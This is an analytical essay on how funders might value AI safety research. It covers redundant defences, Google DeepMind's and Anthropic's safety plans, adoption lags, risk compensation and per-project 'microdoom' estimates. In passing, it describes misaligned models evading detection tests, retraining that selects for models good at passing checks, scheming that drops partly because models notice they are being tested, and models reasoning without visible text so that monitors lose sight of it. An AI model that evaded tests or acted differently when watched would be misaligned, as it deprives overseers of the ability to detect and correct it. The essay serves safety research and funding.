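Even a little extra protection from a second or third technique makes a large difference. When the others are at 80%, the extra work is worth more than four times as much in the better-shot case as in the pure best-shot case. So a funder should be slow to call a technique redundant just because another addresses the same danger.

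Real defences also combine the two structures. The world might need protection against both stolen models and misaligned ones, with several layers against each. Suppose four layers each have an independent 50% chance of being ready, and any one layer is enough to block the danger it addresses. Splitting the layers evenly between the two dangers gives a 56% chance of blocking both, compared with 44% for a three-to-one split.

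### Google DeepMind's plan as a chain of conditions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong goals. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can access. If each line of defence had an independent 80% chance of working, there would be a 96% chance that at least one worked.

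Dickens, whose spending model appeared earlier, considers this the best plan from any leading AI company but reads most of it as a chain. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), he lists eight conditions and argues that the plan fails if any one of them is false. Four concern warning and response:

- Capabilities improve without unexpectedly large jumps.
- Researchers have enough time to find protections once a new ability appears.
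- Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests reveal dangerous abilities that a model has.

The other four concern using AI to help align later AI:

- The helper is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
- Google spends enough computing power on alignment instead of on something more profitable.
- An AI capable enough to help isn't already an existential threat.
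- An AI short of superintelligence can solve the problem.

Dickens gives no probabilities. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of being true, all eight would hold 43% of the time.

Rohin Shah, the plan's lead author, disagrees that its central aim is to have AI do the alignment work. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, he compares AI help to hiring. A manager wants to hire capable people and has to guard against bad hires, but "hire people" would be a misleading summary of the manager's plan. Shah's plan treats automation as a way to speed up alignment research. If the last four conditions aren't essential, the same 90% figures give a 66% chance of success.

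Multiplying also assumes the conditions are independent. If capabilities advance smoothly, researchers are more likely to have enough time and to recognise dangerous abilities, so several conditions may hold or fail together. With eight conditions at 90% each, the chance that all hold could then be as high as 90%.

Shah's objection is weaker if progress is very fast. The plan assumes that capabilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research that go into them, but it sets no limit on their pace in calendar time. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, a critic doubted that this assumption was safe enough to rely on. A defender of the plan replied that the approach should handle larger jumps than those from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which can look sudden to users but gradual to developers. The defender added that continuous progress can still be very fast. If it is, Shah and colleagues expect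 AI to take on more of the safety work, which makes the last four conditions important again.

Dickens wants "breadth-first" plans, in which one action works if condition A is true, another works even if A is false, and a third works if the first two both fail. A commenter pointed out that ideas that take few resources and don't interfere with each other suit this approach, even if each is unlikely to work. Ten independent ideas with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds.

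Another commenter questioned what a breadth-first plan could look like, since people may have to build a sequence of AI systems in which each reliably aligns the next. Even under a breadth-first plan, every step in that sequence has to succeed. If each of six steps has a 95% chance of success, all six succeed 74% of the time. But breadth can help within each step. Adding a second, independent method with the same chance of success at every step would raise the chance that all six succeed to 98.5%.

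### Anthropic's bumpers

Sam Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers* (Anthropic, 2025) proposes a strategy that relies much more on redundancy. The title refers to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. For an early AGI system, the bumpers would be "many largely-independent lines of defense" that detect misalignment, such as examining the model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring the model after release. If any of them gives a warning, developers look for the cause, undo part of the training and try again.

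Bowman doesn't expect any single method to be reliable enough, but thinks that half a dozen good ones could catch any dangerous misalignment in a system of roughly human ability. Suppose six methods each catch half of all misaligned models. If their failures are independent, only 1.6% of misaligned models pass every test. If one misaligned model in ten can evade all six, and the methods fail independently on the rest, 11.4% pass. Bowman acknowledges that failures could be correlated and wants researchers to look for such failures by building misaligned models designed to survive every test. One simple common cause could be losing the ability to read a model's reasoning, which would weaken several of the methods at once.

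Repeating the process creates another problem, which Bowman calls selection pressure. Developers who keep retraining until a model passes may end up with one that is good at passing. How serious this is depends on how often training produces a well-aligned model in the first place. Assume that well-aligned models always pass:

| Training attempts that produce a well-aligned model | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned, if 1.6% of misaligned models evade the tests | The same chance, if 11.4% evade them |
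|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 6% | 31% |
| 1% | 61% | 92% |

The same tests can therefore give good assurance if alignment is fairly easy and almost none if it is very hard. Bowman says the approach is meant mainly for problems of intermediate difficulty. He expects its assumptions to start failing once systems reason far better than people, because such systems might find ways past the bumpers that no human tester would think of.

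Developers must also be able to fix the misalignment they catch, and competition must leave them enough time to do it. Suppose the six methods catch 98.4% of misaligned models, developers can fix a model they have caught 70% of the time, and they have enough time in 80% of cases. The whole process then works about 55% of the time. A seventh detection method as good as the others would add 0.4 points, while raising the chance of a successful fix by 10 points would add almost 8. Adding detection methods therefore soon stops being the best investment, even if the methods are completely independent.

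### The least careful developer

AI companies may also form a weakest-link structure. Shah and colleagues warn that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may accomplish little. People who want to misuse AI can also switch to whichever company has the weakest safeguards.

Suppose five companies each build a dangerous system. Four have a 95% chance of keeping theirs safe, and the fifth has a 50% chance. If any failure is catastrophic and the failures are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 41%. Raising the fifth company's chance to 60% would add 8.1 percentage points to that figure, while making one of the other four perfectly safe would add only 2.1.

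The careless company matters even more if every company faces the same unknown danger threshold. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models rivals who choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more useful for winning but more likely to cross the threshold. Only the least restrictive developer's choice affects the risk, so a company that is more careful than its rivals gives up power without making anyone safer. In every stable outcome where companies don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, and the company keenest to win determines which levels of restriction can be stable. If winning is worth little compared with avoiding catastrophe, recklessness is worst with two rivals, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more.

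Polborn contrasts this with an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which one team builds AI first, the others stop, and only the winner's safety matters. If the five companies in the example were equally likely to win, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 86%, and making the careless company 10 percentage points safer would raise that chance by only 2 points. Which model fits better depends on whether the first company to build such a system could, and would, keep the others from building theirs.

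Hirshleifer was more hopeful about weakest links. People have less reason to leave a task to others when their own failure would ruin the result. Hirshleifer thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on volunteers. As the theory predicted, they relied on others' contributions least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. But the weakest-link rule doesn't reward anyone for doing less than the rest, whereas a less careful AI company may win the race.

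Discovering a technique is closer to a best shot, because every company can use the result once somebody publishes it. Each company therefore also has a reason to leave the work to others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit. Outside funding may therefore matter most for research whose results every developer could use.

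If the least careful developer can cause the catastrophe, using the technique is again a weakest-link problem. Suppose an expensive technique would raise each of the four careful companies' chances of not causing a catastrophe from 95% to 99%, but the careless company would refuse to pay for it. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 41% to 48%. A cheap technique that only raised the careless company's chance from 50% to 65% would raise the overall chance to 53%.

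## From a finished technique to one in use

Because a technique protects nobody until developers use it, researchers have to finish early enough before the decisive moment to leave time for adoption:

effective deadline = decisive moment − adoption lag

Cutting a month from the lag adds as much to the margin as finishing the research a month sooner.

Suppose the technique expected 12 months late in the basic model also takes six months to adopt, with a standard deviation of six months. Its chance of being in use on time falls from 37% to 31%, which adds about 2,900 microdooms of risk. But the value of a month of acceleration falls only from 520 microdooms to about 480. The lag reduces that value much more when people know the dates well. For the monitor expected on launch day, a fixed six-month lag cuts the value of a month by about two-thirds, just as moving the deadline six months earlier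 did.

Cutting a month from the lag between finishing a technique and using it saves a full month, however much the field grows. In the whole-field example, a researcher-year of work now makes a technique due in ten years arrive 57 minutes sooner. If the researcher instead used that year to make adoption one day faster, the gain would be 25 times as large, provided the improvement still worked ten years later. A better process for testing and installing techniques could also help many of them at once, much as a later deadline does.

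### From paper to product

RLHF took years to reach customers. Christiano and colleagues published the method in June 2017 and used it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the first deployment was in January 2021, in an early version of a model called InstructGPT. InstructGPT models became the default for OpenAI's business customers a year later. OpenAI described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product.

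Much of that time went into further research, because the 2017 method wasn't ready for commercial language models. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers published work on training models to summarise text using human feedback, and the first deployment came at most a year later.

Anthropic moved faster with constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described them in January. On 22 May, Anthropic announced that it was using stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), and these included the classifiers.

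That took less than four months partly because Anthropic had prepared. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching its previous model, the company decided to protect the next one even if that proved unnecessary.

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI published the original paper, cited in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), in December 2024. That same month, it fully released o1, a model it had trained with the method. The measured lag between publication and release is about zero because OpenAI published the method only once it was in use.

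Anthropic first used interpretability in its pre-release evaluations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the model's *System Card* (2025). One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. Anthropic had published a major paper in October 2023 on using sparse autoencoders with language models. Another tool, from the company Goodfire, exaggerates the differences between two versions of a model to make rare behaviour easier to find.

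| Technique | Published | In use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | January 2021 (default in January 2022) | 43 months (55 to default) |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 | Under 4 months |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024 | About zero |
| Sparse autoencoders in audits | October 2023 | September 2025 | 23 months |
| Goodfire's comparison method | 2025 | September 2025 | Under 9 months |

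The choice of starting date can change these figures by years. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of classifiers that needs less compute and is built partly from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The paper cites a 2016 paper for the idea of probes, so the lag is several years if counted from the probe and almost nothing if counted from the finished safeguard.

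### What successful techniques leave out

Every technique in the table reached a real system. Techniques that nobody adopted have no lag to measure, so the table makes adoption look faster and more certain than it is. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems on which it could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) noted that a simple way of altering Claude Sonnet's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. The table omits years of work on methods that companies didn't use.

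Recent techniques add another bias, because they can appear in the sample only if companies adopted them quickly. Suppose researchers finish techniques at a steady rate and each takes 36 months on average to adopt, with a constant hazard. Someone who looks at the techniques finished in the past two years would find that companies had adopted 27% of them, after an average of seven months rather than 36.

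Most of these companies also adopted techniques that their own researchers had invented. Those researchers already had access to the models and knew the people who trained them. An academic with an equally good technique might wait much longer for a company to adopt it. Goodfire's method is the only evidence in the table against this.

A calculation should therefore include the chance that anyone adopts the technique, as well as the lag if they do. If that chance is 40%, the value of the month falls from 480 microdooms to about 190.

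### Why companies wait

A technique is easier to adopt when it also improves the product. People who rated InstructGPT's answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large. But RLHF made the models worse at some academic tasks, a drop in performance that researchers call an *alignment tax*. OpenAI warned that such drops make companies less likely to adopt a technique, and reduced the drop in this case by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the RLHF training.

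Constitutional classifiers offer users no such improvement. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model and led it to refuse about one more request in 260. They considered this practical, but a year later Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the added computation and refusals had limited the system's use. Their new system flagged one request in 2,000. It used a fortieth as much computation as an intermediate version, which used about 50% more than the original design. If those ratios carry over, the added computation falls from 23.7% to about 1%. Making an existing safeguard cheaper to run may therefore increase adoption as much as inventing a new one, especially at companies that care less about safety.

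Training schedules can delay the use of a finished technique by months. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic introduced new safety training with revised rules, data and algorithms. A company can't easily add changes like these to a model it has already trained. If a developer starts a training run every six months and a technique has to be ready when the run begins, a technique finished on a random date waits three months on average. Finishing it a month sooner has a one-in-six chance of getting it into an earlier run, which would save six months, so the expected saving is still one month. But a team that knows it will miss the next run by a week can gain six months by finishing a week sooner.

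Safeguards outside the model don't have to wait for a training run. Anthropic planned to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of finding a new way around them. Once a company has installed such a system, updates can reach users much faster than the original technique did.

Secrecy delays adoption by rivals. When InstructGPT became the default, OpenAI was already using a slightly different training method that it hadn't yet published. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their classifiers to keep the system secure, which can make sense because attackers also read papers. But if a company publishes a technique a year after adopting it, and a rival takes four more months to adopt it, the rival is 16 months behind. Where the least careful developer determines the risk, the relevant lag is this longer one.

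Companies may also doubt that a technique will work on their next model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* (2025) summarises evidence that deliberative alignment substantially reduces scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals, but some of the improvement came from models noticing that researchers were testing them. Similarly, when researchers auditing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios, though no more often than its predecessors. Such results give developers good reason to test a technique for longer before relying on it.

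Some evidence on larger models is encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. But these failures already had good benchmarks, so the result is weaker evidence about dangers that appear only in more capable models, or that nobody knows how to measure.

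Models also keep changing while companies test a technique. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A monitor that reads written reasoning could therefore become less useful before a company finishes installing it. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now favours research that it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If the decisive moment is a year away, even some of that research will come too late.

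### When a safer system encourages a launch

Even a technique that works and is in use may reduce risk by less than expected, because people sometimes respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. Economists call this *risk compensation*. *Notes on risk compensation* recounts Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no compensation, though it may be hard to detect if people take years to change their habits.

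Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), pointed out that people might adjust their use of AI according to how safe it is. This is reassuring while a system is dangerous, but people may use the system more freely once it seems safer. Sharma and colleagues say they aim to enable the wide deployment of models with advanced scientific abilities. Their classifiers reduce risk if Anthropic would have released the same model without them, but if Anthropic would have held the model back, the classifiers allow a release that carries some risk.

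Binder's launch rule shows how this can raise the total risk. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, as before, humanity should wait to launch until the risk is about 1%. But a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, perhaps in a nuclear war, would launch when the risk is still about 9%.

Suppose the risk is now 12%, so the government waits. A new technique cuts it to 8%, and the government launches immediately. Without the technique, ordinary safety progress would have brought the risk down to 9.1% in 2.8 years. Suppose there is a 50% chance that other countries would have used that time to persuade the government to wait for humanity's 1% limit. Including humanity's background risk of 0.1% a year during each wait, the totals are:

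| What happens | Wait before launch | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technique arrives, government launches | None | 8.0% |
| No technique, no agreement | 2.8 years | 9.3% |
| No technique, agreement to wait | 25 years | 3.4% |
| Average without the technique | | 6.4% |

The technique raises total risk by 1.6 percentage points, or about 16,000 microdooms, even though it makes the system a third less dangerous.

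The harm depends on what the government would have done with the extra time. If the chance of an agreement were below about 23%, the technique would reduce total risk, because the government would probably have launched later at a higher risk. A technique that cut the risk to 5% would also help, despite the early launch. If the government had planned to launch at 12% risk regardless, the technique would reduce the risk by the full four percentage points.

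*Notes on risk compensation* reaches a more extreme result in a model where a single developer chooses how capable a system to deploy. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where C is capability and S is the amount of safety work. The developer values survival at C + v, where v is the value of life without AI, and a catastrophe at zero. Its best choice is to deploy a system with capability C = S − v, or no AI if S is below v.

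With v set to 1, more safety work keeps lowering the chance of survival, because the developer responds by deploying a much more capable system. The result changes if technology or regulation limits capability to 1:

| Safety work (S) | Survival with no limit on capability | Survival with capability limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 41% | 90% |

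Aviation resembles the case in the column with a limit. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be few crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers would have gained little from flying more recklessly.

A commenter replied that compensation requires "meaningful restraint": developers would have to be holding back much of what they would deploy if they weren't worried about safety. The commenter saw little restraint in AI at the time. The post's author largely agreed but expected more restraint as systems became more dangerous. OpenAI's cancelled launch and Anthropic's training delay in 2026 are examples of such restraint, so compensation is probably a bigger concern now. But these delays lasted weeks, which limits how much sooner a new safety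 technique could have brought a dangerous system into use.

*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) compares safety measures to chalk that helps a climber get higher before falling. If failure is certain, and is worse when it comes later because the system is more powerful, safety measures do harm by delaying it. The conclusion follows from those assumptions, but safety research is partly an attempt to prevent failure. The argument is also weaker if a failure at the current level of power would already be fatal.

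*Notes on risk compensation* argues that compensation is usually only partial, in part because people take time to respond. A monitor installed shortly before the decisive moment gives developers little time to take extra risks. If they offset half of the monitor's benefit, the month worth 480 microdooms would be worth 240. Work on systems that companies will deploy anyway should suffer less from compensation than work on systems they are holding back out of fear. Tests that reveal an underestimated danger can even make developers more careful.

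Rules can limit compensation, but they have to cover the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the companies that create general-purpose AI and those that adapt it for particular uses. Weak standards that apply only to the companies adapting the AI can make it less safe. Suitable standards for both groups commit each to its share of the safety work, and can make the technology safer and better than it would be without regulation.

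## Published estimates and a full calculation

Few people have published estimates of how much one researcher or one grant lowers the risk from AI. The existing estimates range from a fraction of a microdoom for a career to more than 100,000 microdooms for a change in how AI companies use their computing power. Much of this gap exists because the estimates count different things.

### Microdooms per career

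Nikola Jurkovic used three simple models to estimate how much risk one additional AI safety career averts:

| Model | Main inputs | Microdooms per career |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 350 people now; a field of 100,000 would remove 20 points of risk | 49 |
| Linear growth | Growing from 350 to 10,000 people removes 10 points | 10 |
| Pareto | The present 350 people remove 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 286 (mean) |

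The diminishing-returns model is the log-uniform model with people in place of researcher-years, so one more person adds about

0.20 / (350 × ln 100,000) = 0.00005.

The result depends heavily on the size of the field. If we use the September 2025 staff count of 1,100 people, it falls from 49 microdooms to 16.

The Pareto model's mean is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. The median person averts only 31 microdooms, and even someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, because in the model a few people avert most of the risk. The model divides the existing field's impact among its members, so it doesn't estimate how much risk one more person would avert. Jurkovic described all the models as extremely naive, and they assume that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

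None of the three includes a deadline, so someone who joins a month before the first dangerous system counts as much as someone who joins ten years before it.

Taylor (2022), in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, also started from an average. In scenarios where safety work could plausibly matter, Taylor gave the research community a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, then divided by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would have far more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would, so an extra person adds less than the average. The commenter suggested that each doubling of total effort might remove 5–10% of the remaining risk, and Taylor added a correction for diminishing returns.

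*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), by a student at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the 5% figure. In its model, someone who graduates in 2029 works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives and produces as much as an average researcher does in 1.7 years. The field's total is about 15,000 researcher-years. Only 30% of the graduate's contribution counts, because someone else might have filled the job. The student put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.75%. With these inputs, the career averts about 0.02 microdooms.

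The 0.75% was a mistake. The student had attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25%. Using 25% raises the result to about 0.6 microdooms.

With the correction, this model and Jurkovic's first one almost agree about the field as a whole, since doubling the field removes 1.25 points of risk in one and 1.2 in the other. They differ eightyfold on how much risk one career removes, because Jurkovic treats a career as one 350th of the field's effort, while the student treats it as about one 9,000th and then counts only 30% of that. The student's model includes a date, but uses it only to shorten the career, not to determine whether the research is ready in time.

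### Estimates for money and computing power

Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated the value of donating to a congressional candidate who had written a New York AI safety law. Neyman estimated that $85,000–105,000 in donations would raise the candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point and that a win would avert 200 microdooms, which implies a cost of $43,000–53,000 per microdoom.

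A commenter compared this with two other figures, a threshold of $1 million per microdoom for a good bet and a rough willingness to pay of $35 million. The commenter called public calculations this thorough "vanishingly rare" and said that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had published nothing close.

Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion to AI grants in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. That would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points at $1 million per microdoom, or by about two percentage points at Neyman's price.

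Estimates for whole policies are much larger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* calculates what would happen if companies moved computing power from customers to safety research early in an 18-month takeoff. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, a reduction of 240,000 microdooms, or from 25% to 14%, a reduction of 110,000. Customers would lose about two months of service.

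In Gan's related model, a short pause at the start of the takeoff reduces risk at a rate of about 2.9 percentage points a month. The same pause increases risk if it starts after about month 16, because the AI systems already running by then are too dangerous to leave in use while researchers work. Both models rely on other people's judgements of the risk.

### One project from start to finish

Suppose 60 people are working on a technique, and a new project adds five researcher-years, or one month of work at today's pace. The deadline is expected in three years and the technique in four, with the same uncertainty as in the basic deadline model.

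If work on the technique grows by 20% a year, the month of acceleration shrinks to 1/1.2³, or 0.58 of a month, by the deadline. Each month adds 1.05 percentage points to the chance that a technique expected a year late will be ready on time, so the project adds 0.61 points.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the outcome depends on this technique, given which others are ready, and a 50% chance that developers use it. The project then has about one chance in 1,100 of putting a decisive safeguard in place that would otherwise have come too late. If the safeguard removes 5 points of risk, the whole calculation is

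0.58 × 0.0105 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.000046,

or about 46 microdooms.

This figure is close to Jurkovic's 49 microdooms only by coincidence. Jurkovic's estimate is for a career of unstated length with no deadline, while this one is for a project of five researcher-years that has to finish before a deadline. The project averts about nine microdooms per researcher-year.

For a sense of scale, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests, as an example, limiting each company to 1% existential risk per month. A company at that limit would create 46 microdooms of risk in a little over three hours.

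### Which inputs matter most

Most of these inputs could be very different. A one-month speedup could shrink to 0.16 months if the deadline is ten years away, or remain a full month if the work keeps its lead. If people know the dates well, a month could add 0.07 points for a technique expected a year after launch, or 10.9 points for one expected on launch day.

The risk removed depends on the total risk and the share of it that the technique can prevent. The student's post cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5%. If the technique prevents a tenth of that, it removes 0.5 percentage points. The AI Futures Project's estimate is 75%, and preventing a quarter of that would remove about 19 points. The ranges for the other two inputs are guesses.

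Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Central value | Range | Microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the month left at the deadline | 0.58 | 0.16 to 1 | 13 to 79 |
| Gain in on-time probability per month (points) | 1.05 | 0.07 to 10.9 | 3 to 470 |
| Chance that the outcome depends on this technique | 30% | 10% to 90% | 15 to 140 |
| Chance that developers use it | 50% | 25% to 100% | 23 to 91 |
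| Risk removed (points) | 5 | 0.5 to 19 | 5 to 170 |

The project averts 0.014 microdooms with every input at its lowest and about 18,000 with every input at its highest. This range spans six orders of magnitude, but the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

If each input is instead log-uniform over its range and independent of the others, the median result is about 16 microdooms. 90% of results lie between 0.6 and 450 microdooms, which is still a spread of almost three orders of magnitude.

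The gain per month and the risk removed account for about 80% of that spread on a logarithmic scale. If forecasters could settle the gain per month, the spread would shrink to two orders of magnitude. Settling the chance of adoption would hardly narrow it. For this project, better estimates of when the technique will be ready and when developers will need it are therefore more useful than better estimates of who will use it.

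In a forecasting tournament that the student's post cites, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, which is far below the range in the table. If the technique removed a tenth of that risk, the project would avert only 0.35 microdooms. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to give their estimate less weight but doesn't prove that they were wrong about extinction.

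### Guessed inputs

The AI Safety Research Fund, which plans to support individual researchers and new organisations, rejects this kind of calculation. It says the mathematics is often meaningless and that people mostly use it to justify intuitions they already had.

Much of this is true. Of the five inputs in the example, only the field's growth rate has much data behind it. Without making an arithmetic error, a supporter of the project could choose a gain of 10.9 points per month and report 470 microdooms, while a critic could choose 0.07 and report three.

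One of the most important inputs in the student's post was wrong by a factor of 33, and the student couldn't say where the figure had come from. After the correction, the student endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too.

But a reader could find the mistake because the post listed its inputs. A funder who feels that a project is promising has also guessed at the deadline, the competition and the chance of adoption, but nobody can check those guesses. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) makes this case for writing out every assumption. Robins isn't confident that the answer is right, but thinks the exercise helps people think clearly and discuss their disagreements.

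Grantmakers can also agree on the total risk and the likely deadlines before they look at any applications, which makes it harder to adjust those numbers later to favour a particular project.

### Multiplied errors

Multiplying several uncertain numbers produces a very lopsided distribution, in which a few high results pull up the average. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" in such cases. Bates gives 1.6% as a best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI, but prefers to show the whole distribution.

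In the example, the mean is about 98 microdooms, six times the median, and fewer than one in five results exceed the mean. A funder who wants to avert as much risk as possible across many grants should still use the mean, because a few very valuable projects can make up for many that achieve little. But the mean depends heavily on the top of each range, which is usually the part people know least about. If the highest plausible gain per month were 2.1 points instead of 10.9, the mean would fall to 27 microdooms.

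Funders also choose the projects that look best, whose estimates tend to be too high. Suppose real projects typically differ from the average by a factor of three, while the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of eight. If both follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, a project that appears to be ten times as good as the average is probably less than twice as good. This correction often changes the estimate more than any refinement to the model would, so a remarkable estimate is mainly a reason to check the inputs.

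### Projects that do harm

All the results so far are positive because every input is positive. But safety research can also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Critics say RLHF did this, and a commenter on the student's post believes that much past safety research did too.

A small acceleration is enough to cancel the benefit. In the earlier example with four techniques, moving the deadline a month closer added 1,350 microdooms. Applying the same 30% and 50% chances to each technique lowers that to about 200. A project that averts 46 microdooms but brings the deadline forward by a week therefore has no net benefit. Christiano guessed that RLHF brought it forward by a few days.

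Taylor replied that any harm would have to be very large to outweigh the chance of preventing extinction. This isn't convincing, because hastening a dangerous system also changes the chance of extinction, so the harm can easily be as large as the benefit.

A better reply is to include the harm in the calculation. Another commenter on the student's post quoted the default settings that the research group Rethink Priorities uses for a small project on AI misalignment. Under those settings, the project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance of doing good if it has one. If good and bad effects are equally large, the expected harm cancels three-sevenths of the expected benefit, reducing 46 microdooms to 26. If the bad effects are more than 2.3 times as large as the good ones, the project does harm on average.

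These settings are also guesses, but they show that a funder has to consider how a project could speed up AI as carefully as how it could help. *When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that highly theoretical work adds more than empirical work because nobody else would be likely to do it. Such work may also be harder to turn into a product. However, it may never lead to a usable technique.

### Decisions that rough figures can support

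An estimate that is uncertain by three orders of magnitude can still be enough to make a decision if it is far enough from the threshold. If a researcher-year costs $300,000, the project costs $1.5 million, or about $33,000 per microdoom averted. It meets the bar of $1 million per microdoom if it averts at least 1.5 microdooms, which it does in almost nine out of ten results, ignoring possible harm.

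The same figure can't show that the project is a better use of money than the donations Neyman recommended. The central estimate is lower than Neyman's $43,000–53,000 per microdoom, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

Some conclusions about total spending are less sensitive to the inputs. According to Gilson (2026), Jones couldn't say exactly how much should be spent on AI risk. But *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) converts the low end of Jones's range, 1% of American GDP, to about $290 billion a year. That is almost 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI, so even if the estimate were 100 times too high, it would still support spending more than that one funder does.

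Comparisons between similar projects are also more reliable than the individual figures, because shared inputs cancel out. If two projects would speed up the same technique, one by a week and the other by a month, the second is about four times as valuable whatever the total risk is. If they would speed up different techniques against the same danger, the total risk still cancels out, and the funder can concentrate on when each technique is due and whether either would make the other unnecessary.

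The student instead compared a safety career with donating to global health charities, and concluded that the career did as much good as giving them $5.1 million a year. Several commenters thought that someone already worried about existential risk would do better to compare the career with funding other safety researchers or preventing pandemics. Placing an enormous value on humanity's future makes all of these options look excellent, so it can't help anyone choose between them.
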